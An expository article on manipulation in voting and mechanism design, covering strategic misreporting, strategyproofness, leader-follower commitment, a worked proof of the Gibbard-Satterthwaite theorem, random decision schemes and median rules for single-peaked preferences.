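# Manipulation in social choice and mechanism design: misreporting, incentive compatibility and leader-follower models

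## What it means to misreport and what it means to move first

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision, as voters do in an election. Mechanism design studies how to write the rules for such decisions, and also covers auctions, matching schemes and other settings where the outcome depends on what self-interested people disclose. In both fields, only the people themselves know their preferences, so anyone who can get a better result by stating false ones has a reason to do so. Researchers call this manipulation. Game theorists also study leader-follower models, in which one player commits to a course of action and another observes the commitment before choosing. The leader can influence the follower's choice through this commitment, without lying.

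### Agents, types and rules

An *agent* is anyone whose preferences bear on the decision, such as a voter or a bidder, and an *outcome* is anything the group might end up with. Agent $i$ has a *type* $\theta_i$, which is her private information, usually her preferences over the outcomes. Her payoff from outcome $o$ is $u_i(\theta_i, o)$. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* illustrates the notation with an auction for one item. A bidder's type is the amount the item is worth to her, and her payoff is that amount if she receives the item and zero if she does not. Everyone can know this formula, but only she knows the amount needed to calculate her payoff. When money changes hands, theorists usually subtract her payment from $u_i$.

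A *rule* $f$ is a function from the agents' reported preferences to an outcome; in an election it is a voting rule. A *mechanism* is more general. It consists of the messages agents may send and the outcome and any payments that each combination of messages produces. In a *direct mechanism* an agent's only message is a report of her type, so a voting rule is a direct mechanism without payments. By the revelation principle, a direct mechanism with truthful reports can reproduce whatever any mechanism achieves in equilibrium, so concentrating on direct mechanisms loses little generality.

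*Misreporting* means reporting a type other than one's own. Sato (2012), in *Why does manipulation of social choices matter?*, points out that a false ranking may leave the outcome unchanged. A rule is *manipulable* if some agent, in some situation, gains by misreporting.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. They use the plurality rule, under which each ballot gives one point to its top candidate and the candidate with the most points wins. Ties go to the candidate earlier in the alphabet. Voter 1 puts a first and voter 2 puts b first. Voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If she votes honestly, the three candidates tie and a wins, which is the result she likes least. If she puts b first, b wins by two votes to one. She can't make c win with any ballot, so b is the best result she can get.

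Conitzer and Walsh concede that one may doubt whether such voting is "manipulative" in the ordinary sense, and they use the word as a technical term for strategic misreporting. The doubt is reasonable, because voter 3 could announce her plan to everyone and voter 1 still could not cast a ballot that would stop it.

### Truth always, or truth on average

A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $\theta_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except $i$. The condition is

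$$u_i\big(\theta_i, f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\theta_i, f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i})\big)$$

for every agent $i$, every true type $\theta_i$, every false report $\theta_i'$ and every $\theta_{-i}$. The true type appears as the first argument of $u_i$ on both sides, because a lie changes the outcome and leaves the agent's tastes alone. Under a strategyproof rule she needs no information about anybody else. One counterexample is enough to break the condition, so voter 3 has already shown that plurality is not strategyproof. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, hardly any voting rule is, once at least three candidates can win and voters may hold any ranking.

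A weaker condition replaces "whatever the others report" with an average. A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if truth is each agent's best report in expectation, given her beliefs about the others' types and given that they report truthfully:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\theta_i, f(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})) \mid \theta_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\theta_i, f(\theta_i', \theta_{-i})) \mid \theta_i\big].$$

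Where the mechanism includes payments, each side of both conditions also subtracts the payment that follows from the report.

Suppose voter 3 does not know how the other two will vote and considers all nine combinations of their first choices equally likely. Her chances are then as follows.

| Voter 3 puts first | c wins | b wins | a wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (the truth) | 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| b | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 |
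| a | 1/9 | 1/9 | 7/9 |

Voting for b instead of c now only lowers the chance that c, her favourite, wins and raises the chance of b, her second choice, by the same amount. The chance that a wins stays the same, so voting honestly is best for her however slightly she prefers c to b.

A small change in her beliefs can overturn this result, though. Voting for b helps her only when the other two voters split between a and b. It hurts her when they split between a and c, since a then wins instead of c, and when they split between b and c, since b then wins instead of c. If she likes b almost as much as c, the harm in the b–c split is negligible, and whether lying helps her depends on whether an a–b split is likelier than an a–c split. So if voters with her ranking believe that each of the others is even slightly more likely to vote for b than for c, some of them will do better by lying. In *Ordinally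 Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, Majumdar and Sen (2004) proved that this fragility is general. They required truthful voting to maximise every voter's expected payoff. A large class of rules meets this requirement when voters consider all rankings equally likely, but only dictatorial rules meet it for generic beliefs under which the others' rankings are independent.

Real voters seldom hold independent beliefs, since someone who has come to prefer c may reasonably expect others to have done the same. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, studied voters who think, other things equal, that their own favourite is more likely to do well than any given rival. Plurality is Bayesian incentive compatible for all such voters. The Borda count, which awards more points for each higher place on a ballot, is not, under one standard model of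 such beliefs, however many voters there are. This result favours plurality, but it does not cover the opening example, in which voter 3 knows, or strongly suspects, that b has a vote and c has none. A supporter of a small party who has read the polls is in much the same position.

### Whether strategic voting does harm

How much misreporting matters depends on what the decision should reflect. Sato observes that a designer who only wants a rule that responds sensibly to the ballots does not need true preferences. Most designers want more than that. Sato imagines agents who pick their rankings at random. Finding an efficient outcome for those rankings would be a useless mathematical exercise, so efficiency has to refer to people's true preferences.

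Conitzer and Walsh add four practical harms. First, voters can reach a bad equilibrium in which they desert a third candidate because they expect her to lose, and she then loses even if most of the electorate likes her. This can happen even when every voter knows she is popular, as long as they do not know that the others know it. Second, the count never reveals how much support she had, so voters enter the next election with the same mistaken expectation. Third, voters who understand the situation cast more effective ballots than those who do not. Fourth, everyone spends effort working out how to vote, though all would be better off if nobody did.

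In *In Praise of Manipulation*, Dowding and van Hees (2006) reply that democrats should not worry about manipulation. They first address the charge that it is dishonest. In the 2000 American presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because Nader could not win and they wanted to keep George W. Bush out. Dowding and van Hees argue that such a voter picks the best feasible option, much as a shopper buys beer when she cannot afford champagne. They call manipulation *sincere* when people vote for the outcome they are trying to bring about and could not have got one they all like better. Voter 3's ballot for b is sincere in this sense.

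Insincere manipulation is possible only under a different sort of rule. Dowding and van Hees give an example in which the status quo x stands unless one of the alternatives y and z has more first places than any other option. Four voters put y, x, z and z first, so z wins. If the supporter of x, who likes z least, instead claims that y is her favourite, y and z tie and x stands, so she has obtained x by voting for y. They prove that a rule excludes such manipulation exactly when it is *top-monotonic*, meaning that a winner still wins after some voters move it to the top of their ballots. Plurality has this property.

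They then discuss five objections from Mark Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis, which overlap with the harms that Conitzer and Walsh list: unequal skill, wasted effort, voters who hide their preferences, legislators whose records become hard to interpret, and unpredictable results. They answer that the problem is unequal information, and that the chance to vote strategically gives citizens a motive to learn how their voting system works and what their neighbours want. They also note that people can lie about their intentions before a two-candidate election, even though a false ballot never helps the voter who casts it. They regard unpredictability as perhaps the strongest objection, and accept that manipulation may do great harm in some cases.

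The argument about sincerity answers the moral charge but not the problem of bad equilibria, because every voter who deserts the popular third candidate may be manipulating sincerely. The argument about information is weaker. A voter who doesn't know other people's preferences loses nothing under a strategyproof rule but may lose a good deal under plurality, so the harm comes partly from the rule. Whether citizens learn more when voting strategically benefits them is an empirical question, and Dowding and van Hees offer no measurements. They rightly confine their case to democratic decisions, since an auctioneer has little reason to care about bidders' civic education. They do establish that proving a rule manipulable does not by itself prove that elections go badly.

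### Committing first

In a leader-follower model, also called a Stackelberg model, the *leader* commits to a strategy, and the *follower* observes it and responds. In the standard example, one of two firms fixes its output before the other. The commitment has to be binding, since a sensible follower would ignore an announcement that the leader could go back on.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) works through a game in which the leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

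| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same moment, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. She gets 1 instead of 0 if he plays Left, and 3 instead of 2 if he plays Right. The follower can see this, so he plays Left and the leader gets 1. Up and Left form the only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If the leader can commit to Down before the follower moves, his best response is Right and she gets 2. Just saying she will play Down wouldn't work, because he knows she would gain 1 by switching to Up at the last moment.

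The leader can do better still by committing to a *mixed strategy*, a probability for each action. Let $p$ be the probability of Down. The follower's expected payoff is then $1-p$ from Left and $p$ from Right. Conitzer describes a general method for finding the best commitment. For each follower action, one finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those to which that action is a best response, and then compares the results. Left is a best response when $p \le 1/2$, and the leader then gets $1-p$, which is at most 1. Right is a best response when $p \ge 1/2$, and she then gets $3(1-p) + 2p = 3-p$, which is at most 2.5, reached at $p = 1/2$.

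The follower must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a coin and showed him the result, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and her average payoff would be 1.5.

At exactly $p = 1/2$ the follower is indifferent. If he plays Left, the leader's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Theorists usually settle the matter by assumption. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* the leader makes her best commitment and the follower a best response to it, with his ties broken in her favour. With $x$ for the leader's mixed strategy, $y$ for the follower's, and $BR(x)$ for the set of his best responses to $x$, the equilibrium pair $(x^*, y^*)$ satisfies

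$$u_L(x^*, y^*) = \max_{x}\; \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x, y).$$

The quantity on the right is the *Stackelberg value*, here 2.5. It is at least the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, because she could commit to her equilibrium strategy and the follower's equilibrium strategy would still be a best response.

The leader's payoff can depend on the assumption about ties. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that in almost all finite games the leader has a unique optimal commitment, and that if this commitment is mixed, the follower has another best response that leaves her worse off. She can usually break the tie by changing her probabilities slightly. At $p = 0.51$, Right is strictly better for the follower and she still gets 2.49. But playing Left there would lower his payoff by only 0.02 and hers by 2, so a commitment this close to the tie depends on the follower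 never making even a tiny mistake.

### Two senses of manipulation

Voter 3 and the leader both change the result to their own advantage. Voter 3 does so by misreporting to a rule that turns ballots into a winner in a fixed way. The leader states nothing false but exerts *influence*, which means she changes what another agent chooses. Agents can influence others through commitments, payments or information. Dowding and van Hees likewise distinguish strategic voting from agenda setting. In everyday speech, not all influence counts as manipulative, and Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, use two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, to distinguish the influence that does. An open commitment that the leader keeps appears to be honest enough, yet it can still hurt the follower, whose payoff falls from 1 in the Nash equilibrium to 0.5 against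 the even mixture.

The leader could find that mixture only because she knew the follower's payoffs. If she has to learn them from him, he becomes an agent with a type to report. If he persuades her that he will play Right only when she is certain to play Down, she will commit to Down, and his payoff will return to 1.

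## The proof that almost every voting rule can be manipulated, 1951 to 1977

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about how a group could combine its members' rankings into a single ranking of all the alternatives, which is a harder task than choosing a winner. The obvious method, a majority vote on each pair, can fail. Suppose voter 1 ranks three candidates in the order a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no candidate can be ranked first.

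Arrow proved that every other method has a serious fault too. Salles gives the standard version, with four conditions, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. The method must work for every combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers a to b, the group must prefer a to b. The group's order of a and b must depend only on how the members order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. And nobody may be a dictator, someone whose preferences always become the group's. With at least two people and at least three alternatives, no method meets all four conditions. For three people and three alternatives, this rules out every possible method, a number Salles puts at 1 followed by more than 2,400 zeros.

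According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible, while the economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone are not enough to make satisfactory social choices. But the theorem takes people's rankings as given, and an election needs only a winner, not a full ranking. Plurality violates independence, as Salles notes, but many countries use it. So it remained possible that some sensible voting rule gave nobody a reason to lie.

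According to Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* (2009), William Vickrey, another economist, argued in 1960 that nobody can manipulate a method that satisfies independence and never penalises an alternative for rising on the ballots. He conjectured that, conversely, any method safe from manipulation must have both properties. In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson remarked in passing that a voting procedure in which strategic voting never benefits a voter seemed unlikely to exist. They proved something similar, but only for a class of procedures they called majority games. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the general result in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

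### Gibbard's theorem and the version for ranked ballots

Gibbard's 1973 theorem is not really about ballots. It concerns what he called a *game form*, which is a mechanism without chance, and he called the players' messages *strategies*. A strategy can be a ranking, a set of ticks on a ballot or a complete plan for a vote with several rounds. A strategy is *dominant* for a player with given preferences if it does at least as well for her as any other, whatever the rest do. Gibbard proved the following:

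*If a game form has at least three possible outcomes, and every player has a dominant strategy for every preference she might hold, then one player is a dictator. For each outcome she has a strategy that produces it, whatever the others do.*

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is the special case in which each strategy is a ranking:

*If at least three alternatives can win under a voting rule that uses no chance, and voters may hold any ranking, then the rule is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial. One voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.*

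An honest ranked ballot is the voter's true ranking, so one can ask whether honesty is always best. A game form has no honest strategy until someone specifies which strategy truthfully expresses which preferences. Gibbard therefore asked only whether each player has a strategy that is always best.

The more general result matters because a reformer might hope to prevent manipulation by redesigning the ballot. Under approval voting, for example, each voter ticks as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. Suppose ties go to the candidate earlier in the alphabet, and one of three voters prefers c to b and b to a. If the other two tick a and b respectively, she needs to tick b, since otherwise a wins. If they tick b and c, she needs to tick c but not b, since otherwise b wins. No ballot is best in both cases. Gibbard's theorem implies that under every kind of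 ballot, some voter with some preferences will have no ballot that is best whatever the others do, unless there is a dictator or fewer than three outcomes are possible.

Gibbard derived his result from Arrow's theorem. Assuming that every voter always has a dominant strategy, he built a group ranking by comparing each pair x and y according to which would win if every voter moved both to the top of her ranking and kept them in the same order. He showed that this group ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one against dictators, so there must be a dictator. Satterthwaite's 1975 article contains a direct proof, and several authors have since found shorter ones.

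### From strategyproofness to a dictator

This proof is from Reny (2001), *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, and uses a procedure invented by John Geanakoplos. There are $n$ voters with strict rankings, and a *profile* is a list of their $n$ ballots. The rule is strategyproof, and at least three alternatives each win at some profile.

The first step is to show that the rule is *monotonic*, meaning that if a wins at some profile, it still wins after voters change their ballots without moving any alternative from below a to above it. Voters can make their changes one at a time, so it is enough to consider one voter who replaces a ranking $R$ with $R'$. Suppose this changes the winner from a to another alternative d. A voter whose true ranking is $R$ must prefer a to d, or she would gain by reporting $R'$. So a is above d in $R$, and therefore also in $R'$. But then a voter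 whose true ranking is $R'$ gets d if she is honest and a if she reports $R$, so she gains by lying, which contradicts strategyproofness.

*Unanimity* follows. For any alternative a, some profile makes a the winner. If every voter moves a to the top of their ballot, a still wins by monotonicity, and it still wins however they reorder the alternatives below it. So any alternative wins whenever everyone ranks it first.

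Two further facts will be useful.

- If everyone ranks c above b, then b cannot win. If b did win, it would still win after everyone moved c to the top, since c was above b already. By unanimity, though, c wins there.
- If a wins, and some voters then swap a and b where the two are neighbours on their ballots, the new winner is a or b. If some other alternative d won after the swap, swapping back would move nothing past d, so d would have won in the first place.

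In the starting profile, every voter ranks a first and b last, so a wins. Voter 1 then raises b one place at a time until it is at the top, with a second. While b is below a, monotonicity keeps a as the winner. When b passes a, the winner either stays a or becomes b. If it stays a, voter 2 does the same, then voter 3, and so on. Once everyone has b at the top, b must win, so the winner switches from a to b at some voter $k$, called the *pivotal voter*.

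The rest of the argument uses six profiles. Each entry lists a ballot from top to bottom, and the dots stand for the remaining alternatives.

| Profile | Voters before $k$ | Voter $k$ | Voters after $k$ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b a … | a b … | a … b | a |
| 2 | b a … | b a … | a … b | b |
| 3 | b … a | a b … | … a b | a |
| 4 | b … a | b a … | … a b | b |
| 5 | … c b a | a c b … | … c a b | a |
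| 6 | … c b a | a c b … | … c b a | a |

Profiles 1 and 2 are the situations just before and just after voter $k$ moves b above a.

Profile 4 comes from profile 2 when the other voters lower a. Nothing moves from below b to above it, so b still wins.

Profile 3 differs from profile 4 only in that voter $k$ has swapped a and b, so either a or b wins at profile 3. If b won there, it would also win at profile 1, because going from 3 to 1 moves nothing above b. But a wins at profile 1, so a wins at profile 3.

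Profile 5 brings in a third alternative, c. Compared with profile 3, no alternative has moved from below a to above it, because the voters before $k$ already had a last, voter $k$ still has it first, and the voters after $k$ still have it above only b. So a wins.

In profile 6, the voters after $k$ have swapped a and b, so a or b wins. Everyone ranks c above b, so b cannot win, and a wins again.

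So a wins at profile 6 even though everyone except voter $k$ puts it last. Switching to any other profile in which $k$ puts a first cannot move an alternative from below a to above it, because a stays first on $k$'s ballot and had nothing below it on the others. By monotonicity, a wins whenever voter $k$ puts it first.

The choice of a was arbitrary, so every alternative has a voter who can impose it by ranking it first. If one voter could impose a and another could impose b, both could do so in the same election, but the rule chooses only one winner. The same voter can therefore impose every alternative, which makes her a dictator.

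The proof uses strategyproofness only to establish monotonicity, so it also shows that any monotonic rule under which each of three or more alternatives can win is dictatorial. Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite published this result in 1977. Reny presents the proof beside a proof of Arrow's theorem, and the two match almost line by line. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, by the computer scientist Tobias Nipkow, formalises the derivation of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem for a proof-checking program.

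### The pivotal step with three voters

The argument yields a manipulation when applied to a rule that is not dictatorial. One such rule is plurality with three voters, three candidates and alphabetical tie-breaking, as in the opening example. Everyone begins with the ballot a c b. When voter 1 moves b to the top, a still leads two votes to one. When voter 2 then does the same, b leads two to one, so voter 2 is pivotal. The six profiles are as follows.

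| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner if the rule were strategyproof | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b a c | a b c | a c b | a | a |
| 2 | b a c | b a c | a c b | b | b |
| 3 | b c a | a b c | c a b | a | a, on a tie |
| 4 | b c a | b a c | c a b | b | b |
| 5 | c b a | a c b | c a b | a | c |
| 6 | c b a | a c b | c b a | a | c |

Plurality departs from the proof between profiles 3 and 5. Voter 2 swaps her second and third choices, which makes no difference under plurality. Voter 1 changes her ballot from b c a to c b a, which changes the winner from a to c. If b c a is her true ranking, she gains by lying, because a is her last choice. She is in the same position as voter 3 in the opening example, with b and c exchanged.

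### From ranked ballots back to game forms

The theorem on game forms now follows without using Arrow's theorem. Suppose every player has a dominant strategy for every ranking she might hold. Let each player report a ranking to an administrator, who plays the dominant strategy for that ranking on the player's behalf. Nobody can gain by lying about her ranking, so this procedure is a strategyproof voting rule.

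Every outcome of the original game is still possible under the new rule. Suppose some strategies produce $x$. If everyone ranks $x$ first and players switch to dominant strategies one at a time, each switch leaves the player who makes it at least as well off, so the outcome remains $x$. With three or more outcomes, the new rule must therefore have a dictator $k$.

We must still show that $k$ is a dictator in the original game, where the others may play strategies that the administrator would never choose. Suppose $k$ plays her dominant strategy for a ranking with $x$ first, but the others play so that $y$ results. Give each of the others a ranking with $y$ first, and replace their strategies with dominant ones for that ranking. The outcome stays $y$. These are the strategies the administrator would choose, so $y$ has won although the dictator ranked $x$ first, which is impossible. The administrator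 later became the central device of the revelation principle.

### Dropping an assumption

With only two alternatives, majority voting among an odd number of voters is strategyproof and has no dictator. A voter who votes for the alternative she likes less can only help it win. The proof fails here at profile 5, which requires a third alternative, c.

The proof assumes for convenience that every alternative can win, but the theorem requires only that at least three can. With fewer possible winners, a rule can be strategyproof without being a dictatorship. A rule that always elects a is one example, since ballots have no effect. Another puts three names on the ballot but holds a majority vote between a and b alone. If at least three alternatives can win and others cannot, every voter can move those others to the bottom of her ballot without raising anything above the winner, so by monotonicity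 the winner stays the same. The rule therefore depends only on how voters rank the possible winners, and the proof applies to those.

Allowing voters to be indifferent changes little. In a *serial dictatorship*, one voter gets her favourite, and if several alternatives tie as her favourite, a second voter chooses among them. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, calls this second voter the "prime henchman". The rule is strategyproof, but the henchman has a say only when the dictator has more than one favourite.

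Restricting voters' preferences can prevent manipulation. Profile 6 requires one voter to love what everyone else hates, and the argument fails if such combinations cannot arise. When voters agree on the left-to-right order of the alternatives and each prefers those nearer her favourite, electing the median favourite is strategyproof. Payments can also help prevent manipulation, because a designer can assume that everyone would rather pay less.

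One restriction that does not help is to require strategyproofness only where people disagree, on the grounds that a group hardly needs a vote when it agrees. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, considered only the profiles at which, for every pair of alternatives, some voters prefer one and some prefer the other. They proved that a strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners is still dictatorial on these profiles. Reny's proof does not work here because it starts with everyone ranking a above b, so they used induction on the numbers of voters and alternatives.

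### Letting chance decide

Gibbard's 1977 article is about what he called *decision schemes*, which use the ballots to assign each alternative a probability of winning. A voter's preferences between lotteries depend on how strongly she likes each alternative, which a ranking does not show. Gibbard counted a scheme as strategyproof only if no false ballot could raise a voter's expected utility, for any assignment of utilities that fits her true ranking.

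The best-known scheme that passes is *random dictatorship*. Everyone's ballot goes into a hat, someone draws one, and its top candidate wins. In the opening example the three voters put a, b and c first, so each candidate has a one-third chance. If voter 3 puts b first instead of c, her favourite loses its one-third chance to her second choice. She gains nothing, because the chance that a wins is still one third.

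Gibbard gives another example, in which the organisers draw two alternatives at random and use the ballots to decide between them by majority. Lying about the order of two alternatives matters only if those two are drawn, and then it can only hurt the liar. But the draw may exclude an alternative that everyone ranks first, which happens one time in three when there are three alternatives.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme resembles these two. Write $d(x,P)$ for the probability that x wins at profile $P$ under scheme $d$. If $d$ is strategyproof, then

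$$d(x,P) = \alpha_1 d_1(x,P) + \dots + \alpha_m d_m(x,P),$$

where the weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ are positive and add up to 1, and each $d_t$ is either *unilateral* or *duple*. In a unilateral scheme only one voter's ballot counts. In a duple scheme only two fixed alternatives can win. In effect, the organisers first draw a voter or a pair of alternatives at random, and then either ignore everyone else or ignore every other alternative.

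Suppose a voter values every alternative in her top group at almost 1 and all the others at almost 0. She would tell any lie that raised the group's total probability. So under a strategyproof scheme, she cannot change that total by rearranging her ballot within the group or below it. It follows that when she swaps two adjacent alternatives x and y, no other alternative's probability changes. If any probability moves, it goes from the alternative she lowers to the one she raises.

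Gibbard then showed that the amount which passes to y when voter $k$ moves it above x has two parts:

$$\gamma(\text{how each voter orders } x \text{ and } y) + \delta(\text{the rest of } k\text{'s own ranking}).$$

He built the unilateral schemes from parts like $\delta$, which do not depend on the other voters, and the duple schemes from parts like $\gamma$, which do not depend on any other alternative. The 1973 theorem for voting rules follows as a corollary. If a rule does not use chance, every probability is 0 or 1, so every scheme in the mixture must agree with the rule. The rule is therefore unilateral or duple, and a unilateral rule that is strategyproof has a dictator.

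Fewer schemes remain if they must also be efficient, meaning that an alternative has no chance of winning when everyone prefers some other alternative to it. With three or more alternatives, only mixtures of dictatorships remain, a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. If the scheme must also treat all voters alike, the only option is random dictatorship, in which each voter has the same chance of being the dictator.

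Even random dictatorship can miss a compromise that every voter prefers. Suppose one of two voters values x, y and z at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Drawing a ballot at random selects x or z with equal probability, so each voter's expected utility is 0.5. Choosing y for certain would give each of them 0.9. Gibbard proved that, with at least three alternatives, a strategyproof scheme that never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another one must be an outright dictatorship.

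He considered all these schemes "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, which seems right for most elections. Under random dictatorship, a candidate whom one voter in a hundred puts first has a one per cent chance of winning, even if the other ninety-nine put her last. Still, the random draw means that no voter is a fixed dictator, and each candidate's chance of winning equals her share of first choices. The drawback is that almost nothing on the ballots can affect the result.

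### Several winners at once

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that the rule always names one winner. In *Strategic Manipulability is Inescapable*, an earlier working paper that Caltech put online in 2017, John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz observe that few real or reasonable procedures do. Fair rules have difficulty avoiding ties. In *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, Endriss (2020) points out that with two voters and two alternatives, no rule that always names one winner can treat both voters alike and both alternatives alike. Suppose voter 1 prefers a, voter 2 prefers b, and a wins. If the voters exchange ballots, equal treatment of voters means that a still wins. But exchanging the ballots has the same effect as exchanging a and b on each ballot, so equal treatment of alternatives means that b wins.

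If a rule can name several winners, one has to define when a voter prefers one set of winners to another. Earlier theorems assumed that all voters held the same beliefs about how ties would be resolved. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, dropped nearly all such assumptions. Endriss states their theorem using optimists, who judge a set of winners by the member they like best, and pessimists, who judge it by the member they like least. If there are at least three alternatives, each of them is the sole winner at some profile, and neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying, then the rule has a *weak dictator*, a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

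A weak dictator need not have much power. A rule that declares every voter's first choice a winner treats all voters alike, and each of them is a weak dictator. An optimist already has her favourite in the winning set. A pessimist can't remove the other voters' favourites, which include whatever she dislikes most in the set. So neither has a reason to lie. But in a large election nearly every candidate would win, and another method would have to choose between them.

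How ties are broken affects whether voters can gain by misreporting. Suppose voters 1 and 2 put a first, voter 3 puts c first, and a fair draw settles ties. If everyone is honest, a and c each have a one-half chance. Now let voter 1, whose true ranking is a, b, c, put b first. All three candidates are then in the draw, and the chance that c wins falls from one half to one third. If she values a at 1 and c at 0, she gains whenever she values b at more than one half. If the organisers instead break the tie by drawing a ballot, the procedure becomes random dictatorship and she has no incentive to misreport. This supports Gibbard's view that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties can be manipulated without knowing how the ties will be broken.

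### How often, how hard and how costly

The theorem gives no count of the profiles at which somebody has a reason to lie. With three voters and three candidates there are 216 possible profiles, and under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking somebody can gain by lying at 36 of them. Another rule elects voter 1's favourite except when voter 1 reports a, b, c and the other two both report b, c, a, in which case b wins. The exception keeps this rule from being dictatorial, so the theorem implies that it can be manipulated, but somebody can gain by lying at only 5 of the 216 profiles. Hardly anyone would prefer it to plurality for that reason, because rarity of manipulation is worth having only if the rule is also a decent way to choose.

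The theorem also does not imply that voters can find the lies that would help them. Voter 3 needed to know only that b had one vote and c had none. Under a more complicated rule, she might need to know every other ballot and work through a long calculation. Vlek notes that some voters will lack the information and others will refuse to lie. Endriss shows that under the antiplurality rule, where each voter in effect votes against one candidate, a voter who knows only which candidate is set to win has no safe way to gain by lying. Computer scientists later studied how rare manipulation is and how hard it is to compute.

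The theorem also leaves open how much harm manipulation does. It uses only rankings, so it treats a voter who gains slightly by lying the same as one who avoids a disaster. It doesn't cover the effects on anyone else, and it compares a lie with the truth while everyone else's ballot stays fixed. When several people lie at once, the result can be different. Suppose voter 1 puts a first, voter 2 ranks the candidates b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, b, a. If all three vote honestly under plurality, the candidates tie and a wins the tie-break. Either voter 2 or voter 3 could prevent that by voting for the other's favourite. If both do so, the three candidates tie again and a still wins.

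## Rules that make truth the best report, 1948 to 1981

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the alternatives, but in many decisions their rankings follow a pattern. If a committee has to set a budget between 0 and 100, a member whose ideal figure is 40 will usually prefer 50 to 60, and 60 to 70. Preferences of this kind, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948, allow a sensible rule under which nobody gains by misreporting. Between 1961 and 1973, other economists found that a rule can also make truth the best report by charging people money.

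### Single-peaked preferences and the median

When the alternatives lie on a line, an agent's preference is *single-peaked* if she has one best point $p$, called the *peak*, and always prefers the nearer of two alternatives on the same side of it. In symbols, she prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever $y < x < p$ or $p < x < y$. The definition does not restrict how she compares alternatives on opposite sides of her peak, so an agent with a peak at 40 may prefer 90 to 35.

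Black showed that with an odd number of voters, the median peak beats every other alternative in a majority vote. If three voters have peaks at 10, 40 and 90, the voters at 10 and 40 prefer 40 to any higher figure, and the voters at 40 and 90 prefer it to any lower one. The majority cycle that troubled Arrow cannot occur here, because it requires each of three candidates to be some voter's last choice, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three alternatives last.

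Each member now reports a peak, and the committee adopts the median report. The member at 40 gets her ideal figure. The member at 10 would like a lower one, but reporting 0 would leave 40 as the median. She can change the result only by reporting a figure above 40, which raises it. The member at 90 can likewise only lower it, so no one gains by misreporting and the median is strategyproof.

Under the mean, members can gain by misreporting. With honest reports of 10, 40 and 90, the mean is 46⅔. The member at 90 can raise it to 50 by reporting 100, the member at 10 can lower it to 43⅓ by reporting 0, and the member at 40 can bring it to exactly 40 by reporting 20. Every report moves the mean, so anyone who dislikes the result can gain by exaggerating, unless she is already at the end of the scale. The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how far away the extreme peaks are.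 That is also the main complaint against it, since the result stays at 40 even if the member at 90 changes her mind and wants 45.

### Adding fixed votes

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, restates his theorems and fills in the proofs. One of them concerns efficient rules that are also *anonymous*, meaning that they treat all voters alike:

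*With $n$ voters and single-peaked preferences, a rule is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient if and only if it chooses the median of the $n$ reported peaks and $n-1$ fixed numbers.*

The designer picks the fixed numbers before anyone votes. Later authors called them the peaks of "phantom" voters. With $n$ real voters there are $n-1$ fixed numbers, making $2n-1$ numbers in all. This total is always odd, so the median is well defined even when $n$ is even. With three voters there are two fixed numbers, and their values strongly affect the outcome.

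| Fixed votes | Result with peaks at 10, 40 and 90 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 40 | Chooses the median peak |
| 0 and 0 | 10 | Chooses the lowest peak |
| 100 and 100 | 90 | Chooses the highest peak |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | Keeps 50 unless all three peaks are on the same side of it |
| 33⅓ and 66⅔ | 40 | Gives the result that the mean would give after everyone had misreported |

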